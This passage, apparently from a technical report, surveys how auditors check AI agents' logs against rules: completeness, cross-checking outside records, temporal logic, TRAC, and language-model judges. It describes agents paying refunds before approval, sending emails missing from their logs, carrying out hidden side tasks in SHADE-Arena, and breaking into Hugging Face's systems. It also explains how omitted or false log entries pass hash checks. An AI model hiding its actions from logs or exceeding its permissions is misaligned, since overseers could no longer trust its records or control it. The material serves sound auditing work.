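The auditor would then have a 59% chance of receiving a log with no trace of the problem, and every hash in it would verify. Some software waits until each session ends, then keeps those with errors or long delays. This helps with finding faults, but it would tend to discard the early refund, which went through quickly and without an error. The shop should exempt payments, approvals and customer messages from sampling. At a minimum, it should number sessions before the software discards any, so that the auditor can see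 how many are missing.

The best test of completeness is to compare the log with records that the operator doesn't control. For the shop, these might include:

- the payment provider's list of refunds
- the mail provider's delivery records
- the model provider's bill, which gives the amount of text the agent processed
- the server logs of any website the agent used

The auditor should check that every refund on the payment provider's list appears in the log, to find omissions, and that every refund in the log appears on the list, to find entries for payments that never happened. Comparing only the totals could miss both kinds of error.

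An auditor can't treat an email missing from the agent's log as the agent's violation until another record shows who sent it. In the email example from Zhao and colleagues, the firm's signed, hash-chained agent log passes verification and lists three external emails, while the mail gateway lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the logging system may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account.

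Zhao and colleagues also prove that some outside evidence is necessary. If the agent sent a forbidden email in March and left it out of its log, the auditor's other records may be the same as if the email had never been sent. The auditor then can't tell the two cases apart, and so can't conclude in either that the agent complied. Signatures and checkpoints don't help, because they cover only the entries that the operator submitted. Proving a violation can be easier, since one confirmed forbidden email is enough.

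*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which the software running an agent kept a hash-chained log of its own activity. The researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications. Checking the chain revealed none of them, while a log kept outside that software revealed all 28.

How independent the second record needs to be depends on the auditor. Zhao and colleagues treat a mail gateway as independent if a different team runs it. That may be enough for an internal audit, but a regulator might worry that both teams answer to the same management. Some actions, such as reading an order in the shop's own database, leave no record outside the company. For these, Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the recorder's checkpoint for tool calls inside protected hardware that can prove which program it is running. An outsider could then verify that nobody had modified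 the program, but the researchers haven't built this yet.

### Entries that were false from the start

Cryptography can't establish that an entry is true, because a hash function works equally well on true and false statements. If the agent records "approval received at 10:02" when nobody has approved anything, the chain will preserve the false entry. Schneier and Kelsey note that an intruder who controls a machine can make it log anything from then on. Even in Crosby and Wallach's design, someone who submits events can submit nonsense. A log is therefore generally weaker evidence if the agent it records can write to it.

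An auditor can instead check the agent's log against records written by other systems. In one of Zhao and colleagues' invented cases, the agent's log contains an email and identifies the permission for it. The permission server recorded that a person approved that recipient and attachment at 10:02:11, and the mail gateway recorded that an attachment with the same hash was delivered at 10:02:15. The three separately written records agree, so the auditor can accept that the agent had permission. In another case, the agent's chat interface recorded that a user had confirmed an email, but the permission server had no matching approval. If the server's log is complete, the email broke the firm's policy, whatever the agent's log contains.

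Agreement between records is weak evidence of accuracy if they share a source. Suppose the shop's agent reports a $190 refund to the accounting system, which stores that figure. The agent's log and the accounting record will agree even if the bank paid out $340. The auditor should therefore find out where each system got its data, and prefer the record from the system that carried out the action.

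The auditor also needs to corroborate times, since rule A depends on whether the approval came before the refund. A dated checkpoint shows that an entry existed by a certain time, but the agent could have written it hours after the event. Schneier and Kelsey suggest that machines periodically store each other's latest hash. If the approval system's log contains a hash that covers the refund, and the approval appears only later in that log, the agent must have recorded the refund first. Someone would then have to alter both logs to backdate the approval.

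### Recovering authorship when logs are missing

Sometimes the auditor has no log to check. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took about 17,600 actions over five days. Brian Kuan, who wrote halo-record, told Zorz that Hugging Face said it could retrieve only some of the agent's logs.

If some text survives, the planted signals mentioned earlier can help establish which agent wrote each part. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent a secret key that slightly shifts its choice of words. The auditor, who holds all the keys, slides a window along the text and checks which agent's key fits best. A change in the best fit suggests that another agent took over.

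In the tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens correctly. Two language models given the same text without keys scored below 33%. Two existing watermarking methods, adapted to the task, scored about 74% to 84%, so most of the benefit comes from embedding some kind of signal, and the new method adds a few percentage points.

A separate test measured how often the method identified the agent that had caused a task to fail. With the agents' names left in the transcripts, its accuracy was between 33% and 54%, depending on how the researchers posed the question to a model. With the names removed, its accuracy was only 21.5% to 24.5%, compared with 0% to 4.2% without the planted signals. These figures aren't comparable with the 86.7% figure, because identifying the agent at fault is a different task from identifying who wrote a passage. The 0% to 4.2% baseline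 is also easy to beat, since those transcripts had neither names nor signals to identify the agents.

This can't replace logging, because an operator who thought ahead to plant the signals could keep a log instead. Heavily rewriting the text weakens the signals, and Nian, Cao and colleagues didn't test the method against anyone trying to remove or forge them. Even a correct result identifies only who wrote the text, so for the shop's receipt it wouldn't show whether rule A or rule C was followed.

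## How are rules about order and timing checked against a log?

If a log has the necessary fields, an auditor can check a structural rule, such as rule C on where customer data may go, with a single database query. The order of the entries doesn't affect the result.

Order matters for rule A. A query for refunds above $200 with no approval would miss the shop's $340 refund, because the approval came one entry too late. The auditor could also have the query compare times, which works well enough for one refund and one approval. Rule B is harder to check, because a complaint may be answered at any later entry or after the log ends, and several complaints may be waiting for answers at once.

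Agents often break rules about order. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) gave seven language models multi-step tasks with tools and graded them on six kinds of rule. Every model had its lowest pass rate on the rules about the overall sequence of tool calls.

### Writing rules as formulas

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs, describes what happens over a sequence of steps. Its building blocks are simple facts that are true or false at each step, such as "a refund above $200 goes out". Formulas combine these facts with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), and with four operators for time:

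- *next*, ○p: p is true at the following step.
- *until*, p U q: q is true now or at some later step, and p is true at every step before that.
- *always*, □p: p is true now and at every later step.
- *eventually*, ◇p: p is true now or at some later step.

For the shop, let r mean "a refund above $200 goes out", a "a supervisor's approval arrives", c "a customer complains" and s "the agent answers a complaint". Rule B, that every complaint is eventually answered, becomes

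□(c → ◇s)

At every step, if a customer complains, an answer comes then or later.

For rule A, ¬r U a looks right: no large refund until an approval. But "until" also requires the approval to arrive at some point, so a shop that never issued a large refund, and never needed an approval, could not satisfy the formula. The correct version allows for that case:

(¬r U a) ∨ □¬r

Either no large refund goes out until an approval arrives, or none ever goes out.

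These formulas are adequate for the shop's short log, but in a busy month one approval would permit every later refund, and one reply would count as an answer to every waiting complaint. Elkoussy and Perez deal with this by adding "for every x in the log" to their language. Their program substitutes each refund's identifier for x in turn and checks each resulting formula separately. This works only if each approval includes the identifier of the refund it covers.

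LTL also counts steps rather than hours. To check a two-day deadline on complaints, the auditor needs either a labeller that reads the timestamps or a logic with a clock. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, notes that simple temporal logic can express "an alarm fires within k steps", but that a cap on the rate of false positives over a rolling period needs a logic that can do arithmetic. A rule that the agent must answer 95% of complaints would need one too.

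### Checking a formula one entry at a time

Alamdari and colleagues check formulas by *progression*. After each log entry, a program rewrites the formula into whatever the rest of the log still has to satisfy. If prg(φ) is the rewritten form of a formula φ, the main rewriting rules are:

- A simple fact becomes True if it holds at this entry and False if it doesn't.
- prg(○φ) = φ
- prg(□φ) = prg(φ) ∧ □φ
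- prg(◇φ) = prg(φ) ∨ ◇φ
- prg(φ U ψ) = prg(ψ) ∨ (prg(φ) ∧ (φ U ψ))

The program rewrites each part of a "not", "and" or "or" formula separately. The table applies this to the shop's log. A and B stand for the original formulas. The customer's first request counts as a complaint, and the refund counts as its answer.

| Entry | Facts that hold | What remains of rule A | What remains of rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
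| 1. Customer asks for a refund | c | A | ◇s ∧ B |
| 2. Agent reads the order | none | A | ◇s ∧ B |
| 3. Agent requests approval | none | A | ◇s ∧ B |
| 4. Agent issues the refund | r, s | False | B |
| 5. Approval arrives | a | False | B |
| 6. Agent emails a receipt | none | False | B |
| 7. Customer complains again | c | False | ◇s ∧ B |
| 8. Log ends | none | False | ◇s ∧ B |

At entry 4, r is true and a is false. The first half of rule A, ¬r U a, becomes False ∨ (False ∧ (¬r U a)), which is False. The second half, □¬r, becomes False ∧ □¬r, which is also False. The approval at entry 5 can't change either result, because False always rewrites to False.

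The customer's complaint at entry 1 adds a requirement, ◇s ("eventually answer"), to rule B, and the agent's payment at entry 4 removes it. The second complaint adds it again, and it is still unmet when the log ends.

Because LTL formulas describe infinite sequences and logs are finite, Alamdari and colleagues base their verdicts on how the log could continue. A rule is violated if every possible continuation would break it, satisfied if every possible continuation would comply with it, and open otherwise.

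Under a strict reading, rule B is still open after any log. Even if the agent had answered the second complaint, a future customer might complain and never hear back. The formula left at the end of the log is more informative than the verdict. If only B remains, no complaint is waiting, and the auditor can report that the agent kept the rule for every complaint in the log. If ◇s remains as well, at least one customer is still waiting.

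Elkoussy and Perez instead use a two-valued reading, in which a completed run either satisfies or violates each rule, so a complaint still unanswered at the last entry is a violation. Their approach descends from process mining, the analysis of business event logs, where researchers have used a similar notation called DECLARE since 2007. The two-valued reading suits a finished task. If someone exported the log while the shop's agent was still working, the reading could unfairly count a complaint the agent had yet to answer as a violation, so the auditor needs to know why the log ends where it does.

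### The TRAC algorithm

Alamdari and colleagues build progression into an algorithm called TRAC, short for Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance. At each step of the log:

1. The labeller reads the history so far and lists the facts that hold.
2. Progression rewrites the rule.
3. If the rule has changed, TRAC stores the step number, the input and output, the facts, and the rewritten rule.
4. TRAC returns "violated" if the rule is now False, "satisfied" if it is True, and the open verdict otherwise.

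The stored steps form a *witness*, which explains the verdict. For rule A the witness contains only entry 4. For rule B it contains entries 1, 4 and 7, so a reviewer can check three entries rather than eight.

The basic version of TRAC finds only the first violation, because a rule that has become False stays False. A second version restores the original rule after each "violated" or "satisfied" verdict, which lets the auditor count repeated violations.

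The reset can also cause errors. Suppose a supervisor approves a refund and the agent then pays it, as rule A requires. The approval turns the formula into True, the reset restores the original formula, and the refund then violates it because no new approval has arrived. To avoid this, the auditor can give each refund its own formula and switch off the reset. Alternatively, the labeller can label every entry after the approval with a lasting fact, "an approval for this refund is on record".

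Alamdari and colleagues prove that basic TRAC is *sound* if the labeller never outputs a false fact and never omits a relevant one. In that case, TRAC returns "violated" only if no continuation of the log can satisfy the rule, and "satisfied" only if no continuation can break it.

TRAC is not complete, so it sometimes leaves a verdict open when the answer is already certain. If the shop adopted the contradictory rules "never issue a refund" and "eventually issue a refund", no log could satisfy both, but progression would still return the same pair of requirements after each entry without a refund. Alamdari and colleagues cite earlier arguments that such formulas seldom occur in practice.

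The condition about the labeller matters far more. Suppose the labeller marks entry 3 as an approval when the agent is only *requesting* approval. Rule A becomes True at entry 3, and TRAC returns "satisfied" even though the agent pays the refund one entry later without permission. A reviewer could catch the mistake by reading the witness, which would contain the false label, but reviewers have less reason to read it when the agent seems to have kept the rule.

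Small error rates add up over a long log. If a labeller is right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 50 labels is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

Many such errors wouldn't affect the verdict, but a single one can settle an "always" or "until" rule wrongly.

### Tests on simulated agents

Alamdari and colleagues tested TRAC on the logs of language-model agents in three simulated environments. In IPC-Trucks, the agents planned how to deliver 20 packages under 27 rules, such as delivering package 2 before package 1. In TextWorld, they cooked a meal under four rules, including one to examine any item in the step after taking it. In ScienceWorld, they worked with a thermometer under five rules, such as measuring a substance's temperature before putting it in a box. The agents had instructions to follow the rules but sometimes broke them.

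The researchers then compared four ways of auditing these logs. In the first, a language model judged the log given only the rules. In the second, it also received one to three examples of compliance or violation for each rule. In the third, it received the examples and a correct list of the facts that were true at each step. In the fourth, the model only labelled the facts, and TRAC with reset applied the rules.

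They scored each method by F1, which combines precision P (the share of its findings that are correct) with recall R (the share of the true findings that it makes):

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

An auditor who finds 6 of 10 violations and raises 2 false alarms has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.6 and an F1 of about 0.67.

Over 40 runs, TRAC with a language model as labeller had the highest F1 scores in all three environments. With small models as labellers, it matched or beat the largest models judging alone, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which costs far more to run. Giving the judges the correct facts did not reliably improve their scores, which suggests that their main difficulty was following the facts over time rather than recognising them.

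The correct answers came from running TRAC itself with perfect labels. That makes sense for rules with an exact meaning, but it guarantees TRAC a perfect score whenever its labels are right. A judge could also lose points by counting repeated violations differently than the reset does.

Labelling was less reliable than one might expect from the F1 results. In ScienceWorld, all six labelling models were right 98% or 99% of the time. In TextWorld, five of them were equally accurate, and the smallest, Qwen 2.5 7B, was right 87% of the time. In IPC-Trucks, all six scored between 77% and 79%. Larger models did no better there, which suggests that the problem was the task or the prompt rather than the models' ability. One possible cause is that the prompt asked about a single action, while some facts in IPC-Trucks, such as whether part of the truck is free, depend on earlier actions. Alamdari and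 colleagues call language models very effective labellers, which fits the results in two of the three environments.

*LogiDebrief* describes a similar system used in Nashville to review recorded emergency calls against written procedures. It combines language models with a temporal logic. The call-takers it reviews are people rather than AI systems, but the auditing problem is much the same.

### Why language models lose track of order

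Alamdari and colleagues generated artificial logs to study the judges' errors more closely. A typical step is "Observed a red oval (number 19) alongside a deer". The facts in each step are trivial to recognise. The events are random, so a model can't predict the next one from experience, as it might predict that payment follows an invoice. Half of the logs satisfied the rule, so guessing would be right about half the time.

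The simple rule was ◇(A ∧ ○◇B), which means that event A happens and event B happens at some later step. The complex rule allowed 16 alternative sequences of events. The researchers first varied the gap between the relevant events from 1 step to 1,000. On the simple rule, smaller models began to fail at a gap of about 10 steps and their accuracy fell almost to chance, while the strongest models stayed accurate. On the complex rule, the strongest models also became less accurate.

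The researchers then asked about 1 to 20 rules at once. Similarly, as the number of rules increased, smaller models grew less accurate even on simple rules, and the strongest did so on complex ones. In the complex version, the average gap between events also changed, from about 23 steps with one rule to 117 with five and 40 with twenty, so the number of rules may not explain the whole decline. Neither more precise wording nor the LTL formula itself reliably helped.

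The experiments used GPT-4.1, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.3 70B, all released in 2024 or 2025. Much stronger models have appeared since, but there seems to be no published rerun with them, so nobody knows at what gap, or with how many rules, current models would start to fail. The judges also had no tools. A current model that can run code could write a short program to check the order of events, in effect building its own version of TRAC.

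Newer models still do worse on "eventually" rules than on "never" rules in at least one related task. *TLA-Verus* (2026) tested eleven models on writing proofs about systems that change over time. On one set of problems, Sonnet-5 solved all ten that concerned something bad never happening, but only seven of the ten that concerned something good eventually happening. GPT-5.6-terra solved ten and four, respectively. Writing a proof is very different from reading a log, so these results only weakly suggest that rules like B may still cause trouble.

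Evidence from a working product is harder to interpret. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Reviewers found 23 defects in 100 generated conversations, and the automatic quality check flagged none of those conversations. Many of the defects involved several turns, such as a customer's "confirm my order" that referred to a proposal three turns back. The check failed largely because of how it was designed. Across 220 conversations, the language-model judge wrote 114 notes about problems with confirmations or the shopping cart. Its scoring form had no category for these problems, so it filed 113 of the notes under "brand voice", and the final check ignored brand-voice scores. An auditor who uses a language model should therefore check that its instructions give it a way to report problems of sequence.

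### From written policy to formula

TRAC's results depend on correct formulas as well as correct labels. For IPC-Trucks, Alamdari and colleagues converted rules that already existed in a formal planning language. They wrote the formulas for the other two environments by hand. Most companies have their rules only in English, so someone has to translate them into formulas.

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, a tool that uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions. For an airline's customer service agent, it extracted 68 rules about replies and 36 about the order and combination of steps. In one conversation, the agent cancelled the right two flights and received the benchmark's full score. But AgentPex found four messages in which the agent had both written to the customer and called a tool, which its instructions forbade.

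AgentPex leaves the rules in English, and language models do most of the checking. It extracts the rules again for each transcript, so two transcripts could be checked against slightly different versions. For an audit, it would be better to extract the rules once and have the operator confirm the list. The auditor should also leave out requirements that the model inferred. For example, AgentPex marked the airline's agent down for not rereading the bookings after cancelling them, a step that came from a plan the tool had predicted.

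Translating English into LTL is error-prone. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports that GPT-4o correctly translated only 49 of 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. In one case, it turned a delayed response into an immediate one. The same mistake in rule B would give □(c → s), which requires the agent to answer a complaint in the same step that it arrives. Almost every complaint would then produce a false violation.

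Later models are better but still unreliable. Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, tested five models on 5,900 pairs of sentences and formulas. Claude Opus 4.7 produced a formula with the right meaning 68% to 69% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 63% to 67% of the time. Accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex, and many were more complex than anything a shop would write because the researchers generated them at random. But on an existing set of 43 simpler formulas, Claude Opus 4.7 was still right only 69% to 76% of the time.

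A bad translation is easy to miss because it is usually still a valid formula. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that language models write grammatically valid LTL more than 90% of the time, but that no study has reduced the rate of errors in meaning below 10% for open-ended tasks. It warns that checking against a wrong formula can return "no violation" for unsafe behaviour.

Bayat and colleagues therefore use fixed grammatical rules to translate each formula back into English and ask the user to confirm it. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) suggests adding short explanations and timeline diagrams for people who don't read logic. Running the formula on a few short invented logs with agreed verdicts is another useful precaution. For example, a log with a complaint at step 1 and an answer at step 2 would expose the faulty version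 of rule B.

### AudAgent and privacy policies

Privacy policies are harder to check against, because companies don't write them for programs to apply. *AUDAGENT* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) describes a tool that checks an agent against a privacy policy in real time, though the same approach could work on a stored log. The tool reduces the policy to entries with five parts: the type of data, how the company collects it, why it processes it, who else receives it, and how long the company keeps it. An entry might allow an agent to collect an email address directly from the user, use it for the task, disclose it to Google Workspace and keep it for 30 days.

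Four language models extract these entries separately, and the tool keeps each entry that at least three of them find. Suppose each model judges an entry correctly with probability α, independently of the others. If m of M models vote for an entry, and it was equally likely beforehand to belong or not, the probability that it belongs in the policy is

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − α)/α)²ᵐ⁻ᴹ)

With α = 0.8 and three votes out of four, this is about 0.94. But models that learned from similar text probably share some mistakes, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that independence is an idealisation. Voting can also discard a correct answer. OpenAI's policy mentions data from temporary chats in its section on retention, but only one model, DeepSeek, found it, so that entry didn't have enough votes.

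The tool turns each entry into an *automaton*, a diagram of permitted states and moves. The email address can move from "collected" to "processed" to "disclosed" while a timer runs. If the agent sends the address to a service that the entry doesn't cover, or uses it after 30 days, no permitted move exists, so the tool reports a violation.

Like TRAC, AudAgent depends heavily on its labeller. Its detector found 75% of the personal data in one test set and 52% in another, and the tool can't check data that the detector misses. The timer also measures only how long the agent uses a piece of data, so it won't reveal a breach if the agent stops using an address after a day but the company keeps it for ten years.

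### Can formalising a rule lose its meaning?

AudAgent's entries are much simpler than the policies they come from. OpenAI's policy gives reasons for using a person's location, such as detecting unusual logins. AudAgent reduces every purpose to "relevant" or "irrelevant" to the agent's task, so a use that isn't in the policy can pass if it helps with the task. Some policy sentences produce no rule at all. Zheng and colleagues cite the statement that OpenAI considers "a number of factors" when deciding how long to keep data.

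In 2019, Andrew Selbst and others called this kind of loss the "Formalism Trap". A formal definition of a social concept, such as fairness, can leave out much of what people mean by it. Alamdari and colleagues raise this objection against their own method, TRAC, and largely accept it. They write that someone has to choose what to monitor, how to translate it and whose interests to put first, and that these choices are social as well as technical. They answer that TRAC is one tool among others and needs institutions around it to hold companies to account. They also warn that too much confidence in monitoring could lead companies to deploy unsafe systems.

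A stronger defence is that the English rule has the same gaps, and formalising it forces people to notice them. When the shop writes the labeller's instructions, it has to decide whether an automatic message saying "we have received your complaint" counts as an answer under rule B. An auditor or a customer can read that decision and dispute it. A language model that applies the English rule directly may decide this differently from one transcript to the next, perhaps without anyone noticing.

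The defence doesn't help if the formula states the wrong requirement. *trajectory-judge* (2026) describes a rule that required agents to take steps in a set sequence. It caught all 50 cases with a planted wrong tool call and raised no false alarms on clean runs. But it also flagged 27 of 47 other agent runs that had passed the paper's existing checks, presumably because the task could be done acceptably in more than one way. Rule A avoids this problem by fixing the order of only two events, the approval and the refund. Rule B is loose in another way, because even a rude or mistaken reply satisfies it.

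## How well do language models judge compliance from logs?

An agent can follow rules A, B and C and still insult every customer. Only rule D, which requires courteous and accurate replies, forbids this, and checking it requires reading the replies. At five minutes per transcript, a person would need more than 800 hours to read 10,000 transcripts. An auditor can instead use a language model, which researchers call a *judge* in this role.

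One objection to using a language model as a judge is that it is also fallible, so its verdicts need checking too. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one behaviour in a fixed text is far easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps, so a model that is unreliable as an agent can still judge logs competently. How well it does so depends on the rule, the prompt and the record. Models can lose track of the order of events, so it makes sense to check rules A and B with a program instead.

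### What a judging prompt contains

For the courtesy half of rule D, the shop's prompt might contain:

- the rule, in the version that was in force
- a *rubric*, which defines each possible result: a reply breaks the rule if it insults, mocks or blames the customer, but a refusal doesn't break it by itself
- examples, such as "You should have read the terms" (violated) and "I'm sorry, I can't refund this order" (kept)
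- the transcript, with numbered entries and a clear start and end
- the form of the answer: the entries relied on, a short explanation, and then the verdict

Dubois and colleagues give practical reasons for several of these parts. Judges sometimes continue the task in the transcript instead of grading it, so the prompt should state the job and mark where the transcript begins and ends. Judges sometimes report content that isn't there. Requiring them to cite entries reduces these false reports and lets a reviewer check the remaining reports quickly. The rubric should contain everything that affects the verdict, so that human reviewers can work from the same text.

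Kirgis and colleagues suggest starting a rubric with a very general question, such as "was the agent rude?", and reading transcripts to find cases where the answer is unclear. The auditor then narrows the question until it becomes a set of necessary and sufficient conditions.

The model also needs the evidence that a person would need to judge the log fairly. If the prompt omits the order record, no judge can tell whether "your refund is $340" is true.

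### Reading each transcript once

When a company adopts a new rule, a judge normally has to reread every stored transcript to apply it. Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) tested a way to avoid this rereading in *Write Once, Check Many*. A writer model reads each transcript once, without seeing any rule, and produces a factual summary, which they call a ledger. Later, a reader model receives one rule and the ledger, but not the transcript, and returns a verdict and a suspicion score from 1 to 10. The writer's instructions forbid judging the agent's conduct, so that the reader can't copy a verdict formed before the rule existed.

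The more successful of the two summary formats was a chronological account of every action with its recipients, amounts and outcomes, with a target length of about 1,100 tokens. Gemma 4 with 12 billion parameters (12B) both wrote and read the summaries. For comparison, the 12B model and a 31B model read the full transcripts.

The test used 900 transcripts, 300 from each of three benchmarks. In SHADE-Arena, an agent does office work and similar tasks, and in half of the chosen transcripts it also completed a hidden side task. τ-bench covers airline and retail customer service, and τ²-bench covers telecom support. Of the eight sets of rules, some forbade a single action, some restated those rules without naming the agent's tools, and some could be checked only by combining several facts, such as "no email to anyone the user didn't mention".

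Scripts computed the correct verdicts from the tool records without using a model. But one early script counted a booking from JFK as using an airport the user hadn't named, although the user had said "New York". Nagarajan and colleagues dropped that rule as ambiguous.

The measure of accuracy is AUC, the fraction of pairs of one violating and one compliant transcript in which the violating one has the higher suspicion score, with ties counting as half. Suppose two violating transcripts score 8 and 4, and two compliant ones score 5 and 2. The violating transcript scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

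The last column of the table gives the 12B model's results when its input was a list of tool calls, addresses and amounts that a script had extracted by fixed rules.

| Benchmark and kind of rule | Summary, 12B | Transcript, 12B | Transcript, 31B | Extracted list, 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena, single action | 0.882 | 0.881 | 0.923 | 0.802 |
| SHADE-Arena, restated | 0.891 | 0.836 | 0.898 | 0.800 |
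| SHADE-Arena, several facts | 0.777 | 0.706 | 0.713 | 0.624 |
| τ-bench, single action | 0.938 | 0.830 | 0.929 | 0.963 |
| τ-bench, restated | 0.920 | 0.769 | 0.829 | 0.932 |
| τ-bench, several facts | 0.825 | 0.823 | 0.905 | 0.496 |
| τ²-bench, single action | 0.979 | 0.971 | 0.992 | 0.994 |
| τ²-bench, restated | 0.966 | 0.816 | 0.969 | 0.980 |

The 12B model did at least as well with summaries as with transcripts on all eight sets. The improvement with summaries was statistically significant on four sets: SHADE-Arena's rules about several facts, both kinds of single-action rule on τ-bench, and the restated rules on τ²-bench.

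Most of the summary reader's gain on SHADE-Arena's rules about several facts came from the rule about unmentioned recipients. On that rule it scored 0.840, against 0.591 for the 12B model and 0.630 for the 31B model reading transcripts. Nagarajan and colleagues also set thresholds meant to keep the false positive rate at or below 10%. At those thresholds, the summary reader caught 60% of the violations in the whole set, the 31B model caught 45% and the 12B model caught 6%.

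The summaries probably help because the relevant facts are easier to find in a short text. Appending the full action log to them lowered AUC on the same set from 0.777 to 0.691. When the 12B model had to list the relevant actions in the transcript before deciding, it was no longer significantly worse than the summary reader, excluding answers that hit the length limit. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from extracting the facts before judging them. A judge can also do this with the full transcript, but has to repeat the work for every rule. Both models are small, and a stronger judge might miss fewer facts in a long transcript.

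Company rules seldom name software tools, so the restated rules are the more realistic test. The summary reader's scores changed by less than 0.02 when the wording changed. The 31B model gave all 152 retail transcripts the lowest suspicion score on one restated rule, about cancelling orders, so it did no better than guessing on that rule.

### When the summary pays for itself

Let W be the tokens needed to write a summary, T the tokens for one check of the transcript, and S the tokens for one check of the summary. Checking k rules separately costs W + kS with a summary and kT without one, so the summary is cheaper when

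k > W ÷ (T − S)

On SHADE-Arena, W was about 31,900 tokens, T about 30,100 and S about 2,100. The break-even point was therefore 31,900 ÷ (30,100 − 2,100), or about 1.14 rules, so the summary saved tokens from the second rule onwards. Checking eight rules took 45,000 to 50,000 tokens with the summary, depending on its format, and 240,000 with rereading. The telecom transcripts were much shorter, so the break-even point there was about 2.4 and the summary saved tokens from the third rule onwards.

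The formula assumes the rules arrive one at a time. An auditor with all the rules at the start can put them in a single prompt. In a test with ten rules about calendar tasks, rereading the transcript this way was about as accurate as using summaries and cost about the same. Summaries are therefore most useful for checking rules written after the summaries are made.

### What a summary loses

When the evidence was bulky, the model scored lower reading summaries than reading transcripts. On 159 transcripts of agents operating a computer, it scored 0.770 from summaries and 0.896 from the transcripts themselves. Most of the evidence was in file contents and command outputs, which the summaries had left out or compressed.

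Summaries also did badly on two rules about message content, one against disclosing private information and one against unrequested transactions or data sharing. The average AUC was 0.559 with summaries and 0.685 with transcripts, neither of which is good. For the shop, a summary might record that "the agent refused the refund and explained the policy" but omit the agent's sneer.

Some summaries didn't record who had acted. In the telecom tests, customers could switch on roaming themselves, but a rule forbade the agent from doing it for them. When a summary said roaming had been switched on but not that the customer had done it, the reader wrongly blamed the agent in 12 of 14 transcripts.

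For rules about a single action, a script may be better than either method. On τ-bench, the list extracted by the script gave higher scores than the summaries and used about 3,100 tokens for seven checks, compared with 13,700 for the summaries. This comparison is biased towards the list, because the script could read details of tool calls that were missing from half of the transcripts the models received. But the list also scored higher on the telecom transcripts, where the models did receive the calls. On τ-bench's rules about several facts, the list's score was close to guessing.

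Any fact left out of the summary is unavailable to every later check, so Nagarajan and colleagues recommend keeping the transcripts as well. The summary also contains names, addresses and amounts, so it does not solve the privacy problem.

### Does the judge apply the rule or react to suspicion?

A language model judge may flag a transcript because the agent's conduct looks bad, regardless of the rule. To test for this, an auditor can make a small edit to the rule that reverses the correct verdict. Suppose a shop's agent refunded $340 without prior approval. That violates "no refund above $339.99 before approval" but complies with "no refund above $340 before approval". A judge that reacts only to the missing approval will give the same answer both times, so one of them will be wrong. It will score zero if the auditor counts only the pairs in which both answers are right.

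Nagarajan and colleagues built 50 such pairs by changing a list of permitted email domains, moving a spending limit by a cent or so, or permitting an action that the other version forbade. The summary reader got both versions right in 88% of pairs. With full transcripts, the 12B model got both right in 60% and the 31B model in 92%. The 12B model did worst on the email domains, getting both versions right in 9 of 24 pairs.

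Another 50 pairs contained edits that should have made no difference. The summary reader was right about both versions in 74% of these pairs and the 12B model reading transcripts in 86%, though the difference could be due to chance. A judge needs to pass both tests, because one that changes its answer after every edit isn't applying the rule either.

The scoring instructions can also encourage a judge to react to suspicion. The original scale reserved scores of 9 and 10 for a "clear covert violation", which mixes breaking a rule with hiding it. An agent that openly pays a refund too early has still broken rule A. When the researchers asked only how confident the judge was that the agent had violated the stated rule, AUC on SHADE-Arena's rules about several facts rose from 0.777 to 0.857 with summaries, and it also rose for both models reading transcripts.

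### Validating a judge against people

Before relying on a judge, an auditor should compare its verdicts with people's. Dubois and colleagues recommend first reading transcripts of different lengths, including extra ones from rare but important categories. The auditor then writes the rubric, tries it on about ten transcripts, corrects it and tries it on more. People then label a *validation set*, which should include transcripts the judge didn't flag so that the auditor can find what it missed.

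The people labelling the set shouldn't see the judge's verdicts. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three experts labelled 100 transcripts without seeing the verdicts. They had the same information as the judge, so disagreements couldn't come from one side having seen more evidence.

Dubois and colleagues followed their own method to build a judge that detects refusals in cybersecurity tests. On 400 transcripts, it reached an F1 score of 0.998 for whether a refusal had occurred. When they reviewed the results, they still found that the rubric didn't cover models that gave up and claimed the task was unsolvable, so they added this behaviour to the definition of an indirect refusal. Once an auditor has used a validation set to improve a rubric, that set no longer gives an independent measure of accuracy, so Kirgis and colleagues recommend keeping a separate set for the final test. The auditor also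 has to validate again after switching models.

Refusals are fairly easy to recognise. *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results for a judge that checked a simulated flight-booking agent against four of its 20 rules, including one that required the customer's explicit confirmation before any change to a booking. Two of the researchers labelled 208 cases by hand and disagreed about one. The table compares the judge's verdicts with their labels on the other 207.

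| | People: violated | People: kept |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: violated | 38 | 121 |
| Judge: kept | 4 | 44 |

The judge flagged 38 of the 42 violations, a sensitivity of 90%, but it also flagged 121 of the 165 compliant cases, a false positive rate of 73%. It agreed with the people in only 82 of the 207 cases, or 39.6%.

Some agreement would occur by chance, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa:

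κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

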